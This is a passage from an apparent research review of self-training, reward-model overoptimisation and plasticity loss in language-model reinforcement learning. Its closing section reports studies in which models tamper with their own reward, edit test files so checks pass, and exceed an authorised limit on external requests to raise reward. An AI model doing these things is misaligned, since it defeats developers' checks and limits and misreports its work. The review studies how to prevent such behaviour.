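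Part of the benefit remained when the model being trained also wrote the checking programs. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 15.8% with TTRL, 16.7% when it checked its own answers and 20.8% with a separate verifier. Two other models kept almost all of the gain when they checked their own answers. The useful evidence seems to come largely from running the program, although what the program tests still depends on the model.

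The next table compares outside checking with TTRL-Guard on the two models that both papers used. Each cell shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to that paper's own TTRL result.

| Model and benchmark | Tool verification | TTRL-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | +3.8 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | +2.9 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
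| Qwen3-4B, AMC | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +1.1 | +1.9 |

Neither method is clearly better in these results. The largest Llama difference, on MATH-500, depends on the weak baseline in the TTRL-Guard paper. On Qwen3-4B, where the baselines are nearly identical, each method leads on some benchmarks. One method changes how votes count and the other limits how training uses them, so a developer could combine the two, but neither paper reports that experiment.

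Outside evidence made a much larger difference when the check was more reliable. Liao and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A verifier translated each proposed solution into logical constraints, and a solver tested whether they were consistent. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training with TTRL, and 78.5% after training with the solver.

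Mathematics problems are harder to check in this way. The verifier writes its program from the answer's reasoning, so running the program can expose arithmetic errors but may repeat a misunderstanding of the question. If most sampled answers share that misunderstanding, the check could give extra votes to the wrong answer. Solving the problem independently, or testing the answer against the original conditions, would provide better evidence.

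## Repeated self-scoring and questions that share one network

A model can also score its own answers without a vote, by rewarding each answer according to how likely the model was to write it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the initial model's influence on this kind of training decays exponentially over repeated rounds. This seems to conflict with *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that majority-vote training converges on the answer the initial model was most likely to give, so the starting point has a permanent effect.

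They are compatible because the first concerns how confident the initial model is and the second which answer it prefers. Both treat each question separately. In practice, many questions share one network, and training can push it towards giving the same answer to all of them, even where the answer it initially preferred was correct.

### How self-rewarding forgets its starting point

In the model that Fu and colleagues analyse, the reward for an answer y in round t is

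r_t(y) = log π_t(y),

where π_t(y) is the current model's probability of writing the whole answer. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers. Training then fits a new model to the differences between their rewards, with a KL penalty of weight β that keeps it close to the current one. The new model does the scoring in the next round, and no outside evidence ever enters.

The analysis depends on the policy condition number κ, which is the average over questions of

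1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer).

If the model gives its most likely answer half the time on every question, κ is 2. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, κ is 100. Long answers can make κ very large. If each token of the most likely answer has a probability of at most 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, and κ is at least about 38,000.

A round fails on a question if the new model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems, according to Fu and colleagues, no method can reduce the failure rate after a single round below roughly

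√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the initial condition number and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. A very uncertain model therefore needs a great many samples.

Further rounds help because each one shrinks the condition number towards a stable level U:

κ_T ≤ U + q^T · (κ₀ − U), with q ≈ 1/(1 + √(nc)).

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any question in any round. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, q is about 1/11, so three rounds would remove more than 99.9% of the initial excess. The final bound on the failure rate, with the threshold raised from one half to 1 − δ, is proportional to

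(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds T.

The theorem has two main assumptions. Realizability requires the set of possible models to include the exact solution to each round's training problem. The margin assumption requires γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, to stay above zero on every question in every round.

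The bound is weaker evidence for repeated rounds than it appears. Because c also covers the initial model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the decaying term is never larger than the one that remains. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, however many are run. The question on which the initial model is least confident also still affects the bound through c.

### Confidence and preference

Success in this theorem means the model gives high probability to its own preferred answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that is certain of a wrong answer to every question has a condition number of 1, the best possible value.

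The proofs also show that the initial preference survives. The proof of the single-round lower bound requires the new model to put more than half its probability on the initial model's favourite. The bound cannot hold for the stated definition of failure, because a method could ignore its samples and return a model that always writes the same text and so never fails. Similarly, the proof for repeated rounds first bounds how often a new model gives too little probability to the previous model's favourite, which remains the favourite wherever it keeps more than half the probability.

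Suppose a question has two possible answers, A, which is wrong, and B, which is right. If training solves each round exactly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, each round squares the odds of A to B. The table gives the probability of A for three initial models.

| Round | Starts at 51% | Starts at 55% | Starts at 45% |
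| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.0% | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The models that start at 51% and 55% differ in confidence at first, but this difference disappears. The models that start at 55% and 45% have the same condition number, 1.82, but become almost certain of opposite answers. The gap in their use of A grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 100.

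After ten rounds, the model that started at 55% would write the correct answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹, so an answer key introduced then would come too late. The theorem requires β to be much smaller than 1, so each round would sharpen the probabilities even more.

He and colleagues assume in their theorem that the answer that first wins the vote keeps winning, and then derive how its probability approaches 1. This assumption is reasonable when there are many votes and a clear leader. When two answers are nearly tied, sampling noise can change the winner, as in the lock-in law of Hwang and colleagues.

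### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They define a sharpened model as one that gives the starting model's most likely answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ, on all but a small share ε of questions. They prove that the number of samples needed must grow in proportion to the starting model's condition number, which they call the coverage coefficient. A single round can come close to this limit by sampling many answers to each question and fine-tuning the model on the most likely one. In their framework, repetition is therefore unnecessary if one round can use enough samples.

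Self-training can make information that a model already has easier to reach, but it cannot create information that the model lacks. Language models often use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model starts its answer with token X 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with token Y 40% of the time, followed by a single continuation. Greedy decoding starts with X and produces a text with a probability of 6%, although the text that starts with Y has a probability of 40%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts, as one round with β = 1 does, raises the probability of starting with Y to 82%, so greedy decoding then finds the more likely text. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely text if its probability exceeds one half.

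In the same example, two methods of self-scoring can lock the same initial model into opposite answers. If all ten texts that start with X reach the same final answer, that answer has 60% of the probability and wins most majority votes. Rewarding the probability of the whole text instead favours Y.

He and colleagues tested sharpening by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding the average log-probability per token. After 100 passes, the greedy answer had switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial preference. In two of the three exceptions, the greedy answer went from wrong to right, and the sample with the highest reward was usually right during training. As in the example with X and Y, sharpening may have brought out a preference that greedy decoding had missed.

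A model's most likely answer is only a modest guide to the correct one. Huang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the most likely of 50 sampled answers with that of greedy decoding, using seven models on six tasks. The most likely sample was more accurate in 24 of the 42 combinations and less accurate in 18.

Answer length causes a further problem. Fu and colleagues assume that all answers have the same length, but longer texts tend to have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. When He and colleagues rewarded a text's probability directly, the model's answers became too short. Averaging over tokens removed the incentive to shorten answers, but the model then padded them with repeated text.

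Self-scoring can add evidence when checking an answer is easier than finding it. He et al. also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether its own expressions were correct. The accuracy of these judgements dipped around step 200, as the model learned to exploit its own checking, and then recovered. This training worked much better than rewarding confidence, probably because evaluating an expression is a separate calculation that can contradict the model's first preference.

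### Why more questions can make training fail

He and colleagues found that the number of questions in the training set strongly affects whether training stays stable, which would not happen if training on each question only strengthened the model's initial favourite answer to that question. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority votes on sets of 32 to 16,384 mathematics problems, always for 600 updates with 32 problems each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer. With 512 or more, the model showed reward hacking, as agreement with the vote kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards fell. In three repetitions, all the runs with 512 problems collapsed and none of the runs with 32 did.

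Repeating the same problems too often cannot explain the failures, because each problem appeared 600 times in training with the smallest set and only about once with the largest. He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, which leaves the model's general behaviour intact. In support of this, they found that the KL divergence from the initial model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. Their explanation does not predict where the threshold lies.

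Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose every question has the possible answers "yes" and "no", and let z_i be the log-odds of "yes" on question i. The log-odds have two parts:

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i affects only question i, while v affects every question, like a general bias towards "yes". The constant λ is the strength of this shared influence. With N questions and step size η, the average change per update is

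dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩.

F(z_i) is the pull of a question's own vote towards its current favourite answer, and ⟨F⟩ is the average pull over all questions. For votes of three, F is the same p(1 − p)(2p − 1) as for a single question, where p is now the probability of "yes". The first term, local sharpening, has a factor of 1/N because each question supplies only that fraction of the training signal. The second term has no such factor because every question contributes to v.

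If half the questions lean towards "yes" and half lean equally towards "no", their pulls cancel and the average pull, ⟨F⟩, is zero. This balance can be unstable. Suppose the favoured answer to every question has a probability of 62%, and sampling noise adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "yes" on all questions. The favoured answer's probability rises to about 65% on questions that lean "yes" and falls to 60% on those that lean "no". The questions that lean "yes" now pull harder, so the average pull is towards "yes" and the shared bias grows. Once the favoured answers pass about 79%, the effect reverses, because a question then pulls less as it becomes more confident.

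The outcome is a race. Local sharpening needs a time proportional to N to bring the questions past 79%, and until then the shared bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N. Adding questions therefore gives the bias more time to grow. Ding derives an approximate critical number of questions,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F(a))),

where δ is the initial size of the shared bias, F(a) is the pull at the starting confidence a, and F* is the maximum pull, reached at 79%. Above N_c, the bias usually becomes strong enough to flip the questions on the losing side.

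In this model, a question's initial favourite answer can be correct and still be replaced, even without any error in that question's own votes. Ding ran simulations in which the initial majority was right on 80% of questions. With λ = 0.1 and favourites starting at 62%, half the runs collapsed at about 536 questions. In collapsed runs, agreement with the vote reached 99.9%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 50% because every question ended with the same answer. Near the threshold, sampling noise in roughly the first third of training determined which of the runs with identical settings collapsed.

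The threshold of 536 is close to the one He and colleagues found, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ and the starting confidence freely. How the threshold changed is better evidence. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60, slightly more than the inverse-square rule predicts. Increasing the batch size 16-fold only about doubled the threshold. When every favourite started at 80% or higher, no answers changed, even in runs with 16,384 questions.

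Shared parameters can also protect a model from collapse. Sharpening one question may make the network more confident in whatever it already prefers on other questions, which speeds up local sharpening without favouring a common answer. If this effect is strong enough relative to the shared bias, the model will not collapse, however many questions share the network. This may help explain why Wilson and colleagues found that training on other questions often corrects a wrong majority.

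### A test on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that predicted whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, the network trained on its own majority votes. A run counted as collapsed if more than three-quarters of the training questions ended with the same answer. One partly trained network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 questions and in all six with 512 or more.

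A second version removed the shared direction by processing the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancelled any bias common to all inputs. Ding then added back a controlled shared bias. The table gives the strength of this bias relative to a question's influence on itself.

| Strength of added bias | Collapsed runs |
| --- | --- |
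| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

This is strong evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, because Ding changed that direction and kept the task the same.

Predicting collapse in advance was much harder. Ding measured the shared and protective effects in each network before self-training, then used simulations to forecast the outcome for 154 combinations of settings and training-set size. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. They ranked runs by risk fairly well, but their average collapse probability was 46%, although 71% of runs collapsed. For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

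One reason is that training changes how questions affect each other. In one of the modified networks, the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. The unmodified networks changed much less, so this change doesn't explain their unexpected failures. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the account of the threshold that He and colleagues found remains a plausible hypothesis. A useful first test would be to check whether their failed runs gave the same answers to unrelated problems.

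Preventing the network from giving every question the same answer is also not enough to preserve accuracy. Ding added a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across each batch. At a weight of 0.5 or more, none of 24 Transformer runs collapsed to one answer, compared with seven of eight without the bonus, but accuracy still fell to about chance. Training could still change many answers together while keeping the totals balanced, and the network ended up following an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums.

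Ding also suggests training on small groups of questions, or starting with those the model is already confident about, but has not tested either idea. Small groups would not correct majority answers that start out wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majorities were wrong. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy on other benchmarks improved, but after 100 updates the majority answer was wrong on all 32 problems. Correcting those answers would take evidence from outside the training loop, such as fresh labels in each round.

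## Learners that fail to recover when correct evidence arrives

Fresh labels help only if the learner can still use them. A greedy process that abandons strategy B never collects the evidence it needs, but some learners collect good evidence and still don't improve. Researchers can tell these failures apart by training a new learner on the data the failed one collected. If the new learner does well, the data were good enough, and the problem lies in the old learner's weights or optimiser state.

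### Iterated RLHF with fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated rounds of labelling stop overoptimisation. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, so its score counts as the true reward. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

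1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picks the better one.
2. A new reward model, with only 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learns to predict these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy for 6,000 steps to raise the small model's score.

The researchers ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four. They first restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round, and overoptimisation decreased. In round one, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By round four, the true reward stayed positive at high divergences.

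Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, although it required four times as much data by round four. Using only the latest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The policy's starting point mattered more. The researchers compared restarting with continuing from the latest policy and with interpolation, which starts from weights between those at the start and end of the previous round.

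| Start of each round | True reward over four rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Original fine-tuned model | Improved in every round |
| Interpolated weights | Improved on average, but badly overoptimised seeds did not recover |
| Latest policy | Fell again in round two, and averaged no more than zero in rounds three and four |

The continued policies failed to recover over 12,000 further steps, even though new labels arrived in each round. Restarted policies improved under the same rule for sampling labels, so that rule alone can't explain the failure.

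The two groups received different evidence, however, because each policy wrote the answers that the large model compared. If a policy writes only bad answers, the new labels only rank bad answers against each other and may teach the reward model little about good ones. A cleaner test would train the original model on the labels collected for a failed policy's answers.

The study also does not meet the strict test for lock-in, because the policy never trained on the true reward, only on a small model's approximation of it, and two more rounds may have been too few for recovery. Interpolation worked considerably better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, so part of the difficulty probably came from the evaluator.

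### Entropy loss and the cost of restarting

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued policies to a loss of entropy during prolonged training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful tokens lowers entropy, so the model explores less and finds fewer new successes to reinforce.

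A policy could be unable to learn from a better reward model if all its answers to an instruction are nearly the same. The answers then get nearly the same score, so the update contains little information about what to change.

The explanation is plausible, but none of the reported runs isolates the effect of entropy. The new reward models may still have overrated the policy's unusual answers, or the policy's weights may have become hard to train for some other reason. Raising a failed policy's entropy while changing nothing else would help to separate these possibilities. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), the usual remedies for low entropy, entropy bonuses and KL penalties, can make training unstable or limit how far the reward can improve.

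The KL penalty in the RLHF study was very weak. Its weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02. A stronger penalty might have prevented some of the early damage, but it would also have limited useful changes.

One drawback of restarting is that anything useful the policy learned in earlier rounds survives only through the labels and the reward model. In the experiment, a restarted policy ended with only 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas a continued one had 24,000. Restarting took no more policy training than continuing, because every policy trained for 6,000 steps per round.

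The time needed to restart training hardly matters for a small model, since four complete rounds took about 35 hours on a single GPU. A developer whose reinforcement learning takes weeks has a stronger reason to keep the latest policy, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that restarting limits the gains from longer optimisation.

### How Q-learning spreads an overestimate

In Q-learning, the learner's own value estimates serve as the evaluator. Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. When the action gives a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

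r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Researchers call this use of one estimate to update another bootstrapping.

The maximum tends to be too high for the same reason that a best-of-n winner's score is. In Q-learning this is called maximisation bias. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the error spreads when the algorithm updates the states that lead to s. With γ = 0.95, an overestimate of 1 adds 0.95 to the value of the action one step earlier and about 0.60 to the value of an action ten steps earlier.

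Q-learning can prefer a branch simply because it contains more noisy estimates. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) gives an example in which going right ends the game and going left leads to one of several further states. Neither move earns an immediate reward, but Q-learning is likely to go left in early episodes because it overestimates the value of the states that follow.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a more extreme example based on roulette. The player can make any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or walk away for a payoff of $0. Each trial updated the estimates for all 171 actions, so there was no shortage of evidence about any of them. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimate for every bet was still above $22.

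By then the noise that had caused the error was almost gone, and the average estimates for different bets were within a few cents of each other. But all the bets were overrated by about the same amount, and each bet's target included 95% of that amount. The step size after n updates was 1/n, so halving the estimates would take hundreds of thousands of times as many trials.

Larger steps of size 1/n^0.8 reduced the estimates to about $9.60 after 100,000 trials. At that rate, halving them again would take three or four times as many trials. Q-learning converges to the correct values with both step sizes, so the roulette example shows slow correction rather than lock-in.

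Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two tables of estimates and updates each from separate experience. To update table A, the algorithm uses A to choose the best action in the next state but takes that action's value from table B. A chance overestimate in A can still affect which action the algorithm chooses, but it no longer raises the value used in the update.

Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. Suppose the next state offers strategy A, worth 0.60, and strategy B, worth 0.70. If one table picks B three-quarters of the time and the other gives unbiased values, the average estimate is 0.675, slightly below B's true value of 0.70. This error disappears as the first table learns to pick B reliably. Van Hasselt proves that double Q-learning converges to the best policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

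In the roulette example, double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning. The proof covers values stored in a table, but most modern systems use neural networks. *Deep Double Q-learning* notes that Double DQN, a neural-network version of the method, only partly removes the bias.

### Agents overtrained on their first experiences

Neural networks can also fail to recover after training too much on their first data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that damages later learning. They studied Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. Both learn from a replay buffer of the agent's past experience.

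In one extreme experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and then trained on them for 100,000 updates. It then returned to normal training, with one update per step, but still had not recovered after collecting and training on almost a million new data points. The rewards were correct throughout, so the damage came from how much the agent trained on its early data.

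A second experiment tested whether an agent was failing because of the data it had collected. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to an agent with freshly initialised networks. This second agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance on the task. The failed agent had therefore collected enough useful data but could not learn from it.

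This suggested a simple remedy, reinitialising some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of results. The Atari scores use a different scale from the robot-control scores.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
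| SAC, robot control from sensor data | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

The confidence intervals for SAC overlap, but those for the other two algorithms don't. Performance fell after each reset and usually recovered quickly. Resets didn't help much on tasks where the original agent already did well. Emptying the replay buffer as well greatly hurt performance, which supports the view that the problem was in the network rather than the data.

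### When the critic's values run away

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the overtraining experiment on a simpler task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. The agent collected 1,000 random data points and trained on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before normal training began. More overtraining generally delayed learning for longer, but the agents could still recover. The different task and larger starting dataset may explain why these agents recovered when the four-legged robot did not.

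They also found that overfitting did not fully explain the failure. An overfitted critic should give correct values for the data it was trained on, but this critic's values became far too high even there. This is optimism in the sense used throughout this report, and bootstrapping makes it hard to correct. For example, if rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. If the critic values everything at 10,000, a correct reward of 1 produces a target of 9,901, so even a full step towards the target removes only about 1% of the error.

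Hussing and colleagues suspect that the inflation starts with actions missing from the data. If the critic overrates such an action, the policy learns to choose it, and the inflated value enters the critic's training targets. Adam's running averages of past gradients may then amplify the error. When the researchers kept the policy's actions close to those in the data during overtraining, the values still diverged, but much less.

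SAC already uses the lower of two critics' estimates to limit maximisation bias, but its values still diverged. It worked better to rescale the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length one, so that the final linear layer alone sets the scale of the values. After 100,000 updates on the initial data, the modified agent began learning immediately. On a set of standard control tasks, it did about as well with eight updates per step as a resetting agent did with 32.

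These results change the interpretation of primacy bias more than the practical lesson. A fresh agent can learn from a failed agent's data partly because it starts without inflated values, so controlling the values can replace some resets. Divergence could also begin at any point in ordinary training with many updates per step.

Runaway values do not explain every failure. In some runs, the values eventually fell sharply, but the network's internal features had collapsed into few dimensions and learning sometimes remained stuck. This is an example of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data.

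*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares unstable values, plasticity loss and overfitting to early samples in environments with random noise. Unstable values were catastrophic, and noise made them more likely. Plasticity loss and overfitting tended to cause only gradual declines. Plasticity loss was greatest very early in training. In agents with periodic resets, the drop after each reset became smaller, so frequent early resets and fewer later ones might work better than a fixed schedule.

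### Plasticity loss in language models

The cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. *AltNet* (2025) divides the remedies into resets and regularisation, which constrains or perturbs the weights during training. Much of the evidence comes from small networks, and it was unclear whether larger language models also lose plasticity.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on a repeating cycle of eight languages, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

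The larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but all the models eventually got worse. The effect was small, with changes of only a few percent at most in the larger models, and it began later in larger models. The onset, in blocks of 5 billion tokens, was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the researchers' fitted law predicts an onset after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model they tested.

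Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes in the data were not necessary for the loss. In the main experiment, the researchers reset the optimiser before each language, so an outdated optimiser state was not the only cause. They also measured the size of the weights, the share of inactive units and the behaviour of attention heads, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

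A larger effect appears when developers train a model too long on example answers before reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows an average that gives equal weight to mathematics benchmarks and benchmarks on other subjects.

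| Model at the start of reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partial restoration | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The overtrained model started slightly ahead but gained less during reinforcement learning, so a developer who picked the starting model by its initial score would have picked the wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the overtrained model's entropy per token was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the model that trained for two passes. During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients, but its weights moved less.

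To restore the overtrained model, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with the base model's and then reset a small set of neurons to their base values. This lowered the initial score but allowed reinforcement learning to reach 17.5. With averaging alone, reinforcement learning reached 17.0, so most of the benefit came from moving back towards the base model.

The experiment used far more training passes than normal to exaggerate the problem. In a second test, on an 8-billion-parameter model that used tools, the final averages were much closer: 53.8 for moderate training, 52.5 for overtraining and 53.9 after restoration. All the reinforcement learning runs were finite, so they don't show that the overtrained models would never catch up.

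In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the term primacy bias to cases where the early experience is pretraining. In a controlled experiment, they pretrained an image classifier mostly on a few common digits and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The share of images it could classify correctly within several attempts fell, but it did not fall when training began from random weights.

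They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on subsets of mathematics problems. Rewards rose on easy problems but barely changed on hard ones, even when the model trained only on hard ones. The model may have lost plasticity, but hard problems also provide fewer successes to reinforce, so some of the needed evidence was probably missing.

When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved a growing share of the problems that the base model had never solved, so it could still learn. But as it learned to solve these, it forgot how to solve some easier ones, and its overall performance fell.

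### What developers can reset

Nikishin and colleagues' resets work because the replay buffer preserves the agent's experience. Randomising a language model's weights would destroy knowledge from pretraining that a small set of training examples cannot replace. Developers therefore need to choose more carefully what to reset in a language model.

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) describes a method that periodically resets parameters while training a language model on preferences. The method improved results on mathematics and general reasoning, but it also reuses data more heavily and changes the loss function, so its gains do not show how much the resets alone contributed.

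Another option is to reset the surrounding training process. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that validation scores on programming problems dropped suddenly during a long reinforcement learning run. In other cases, progress stalled and the KL divergence from the reference policy jumped. The researchers replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's stored state, which restored stability and allowed further improvement. Because they did both at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

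Huang and colleagues replace the reference policy to keep the best answer from becoming rare. In their simulation with exact updates, ordinary policy gradient plateaued for a long time, while a version that replaced the reference every 100 steps avoided the plateau.

Replacing the reference should be most useful before a policy collapses. If the latest policy already gives only a narrow set of bad answers, making it the new reference keeps training near those answers. Returning to earlier weights, or averaging with them, would be a more direct remedy, but the developer must have saved them before the collapse.

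## Whether later training removes behaviour rewarded by mistake

Developers who find that an evaluator has been rewarding bad behaviour may not want to go back to an earlier model. They can instead correct the evaluator or add safety training, and continue from the current weights. This may remove the behaviour entirely, or only in the kinds of situation that the later training covers.

A full test for lock-in would check whether a corrected model eventually catches up with one that never received the mistaken rewards. None of the studies below does this, but several do part of it.

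Two studies suggest that safety training can fail to remove all the effects of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) summarise both in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. In 2024, Denison and colleagues found that models trained on easily discovered hacks could go on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward, and that standard safety training did not prevent this. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking in production training environments led to wider misbehaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) add in *Conditional misalignment* that an Anthropic model still misbehaved in some contexts after later RLHF. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the Denison and MacDiarmid studies used proprietary models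 and reported few training details, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Penalising violations early or late

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested both prevention and correction. The experiments used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model as an agent in simulated workplaces. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and can send requests to an external service, up to an authorised limit. The software does not enforce the limit, and the reward measures the work completed, so exceeding the limit raises the reward. The agent can always meet the basic goal within the limit.

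One version of the model trained on this reward alone. Another lost 1 point of reward in any episode that contained a violation. The table gives the percentage of 48 attempts with each result. A violation counts as profitable if it earned more than any permitted strategy could.

| Result | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any violation | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
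| Profitable violation | 12.5 | 70.8 | 0 |
| Task completed without violation | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |

When Shen raised the limit on external requests, the model made more requests than the old limit allowed, while staying within the new one, in 94% of attempts. The penalty had therefore not simply taught the model to avoid external requests.

Shen then continued training a model that had already learned to commit violations, with and without the penalty. The copy trained with the penalty committed fewer profitable violations, but Shen describes the improvement as partial. Prevention therefore looks more effective than correction, but without a matched model trained with the penalty throughout, the comparison can't distinguish lock-in from slow correction.

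Using fewer flawed tasks delayed the problem but did not prevent it. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, the rate of profitable violations was 18.8%, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on flawed tasks alone. But after 128 updates on the mixture, the rate had reached 97.9%. The other three-quarters of the tasks permitted the extra requests, so they provided no evidence against exceeding a limit.

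*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) included a model without the early error. Its task gives a model two files, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with a program that tests the solution. The model can solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the test passes. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from a stronger model, all of which had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating.

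After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles. A small early error therefore decided the outcome for this model. However, the reward for passing the test never changed and kept reinforcing the cheating, so the experiment did not show whether the behaviour was locked in.

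Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for cheating by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 during reinforcement learning. Each penalty brought cheating below 20%, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. The penalties applied from the start, when the fine-tuned model still rarely cheated, so this was closer to preventing cheating than to removing it once established.

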